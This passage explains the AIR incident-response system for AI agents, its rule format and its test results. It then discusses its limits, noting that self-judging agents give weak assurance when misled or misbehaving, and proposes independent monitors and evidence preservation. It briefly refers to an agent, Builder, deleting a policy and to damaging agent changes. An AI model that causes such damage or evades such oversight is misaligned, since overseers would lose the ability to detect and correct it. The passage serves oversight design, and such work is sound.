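People may respond too slowly when an agent makes a damaging change in seconds. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) presents Agent Incident Response, a system that handles some incidents automatically. It is unrelated to the Agent Incident Registry.

A developer writes rules with three parts. The trigger names a tool, the check describes a harmful result in ordinary language, and the remedy gives the steps to contain and repair it. One rule, triggered whenever an agent runs Python code, checks whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If so, the remedy is to delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive files are exposed there.

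After each tool call, AIR selects the rules for that tool. The agent then checks them against the current state of its environment, the latest result and some of its recent history. If the agent finds a harmful result, it carries out the remedy with its own tools and ends the original task. AIR then has the agent write a new rule. In later tasks, this rule applies to the agent's plan, so AIR can block a similar action before it happens.

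Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that write code, act in a physical or simulated environment, or operate a computer. AIR detected more than 90 percent of incidents. Its remedies and its new rules for preventing a recurrence each succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Rules written by a language model performed nearly as well as those written by developers, which matters because a company may need many rules.

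These results show that an agent can often repair its own mistake when someone has described the mistake in advance. They give less assurance about an agent that is misled or misbehaving, because AIR relies on the same agent to judge the harm and repair it. A safer version would use separate software or another model to judge the harm, and would make the repair from an account that the first agent cannot use.

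Using AIR across a team would also require the log, because a rule for each agent would not be enough to find an incident's later effects. Analyst might already have used Builder's false returns policy before Builder deleted it, and checking Builder's files would not reveal the email that Operator had sent. Automatic repair can also destroy evidence. Before an agent deletes a copied file, the harness should store, where no agent can read or change them, the file, its location and the time it was copied.
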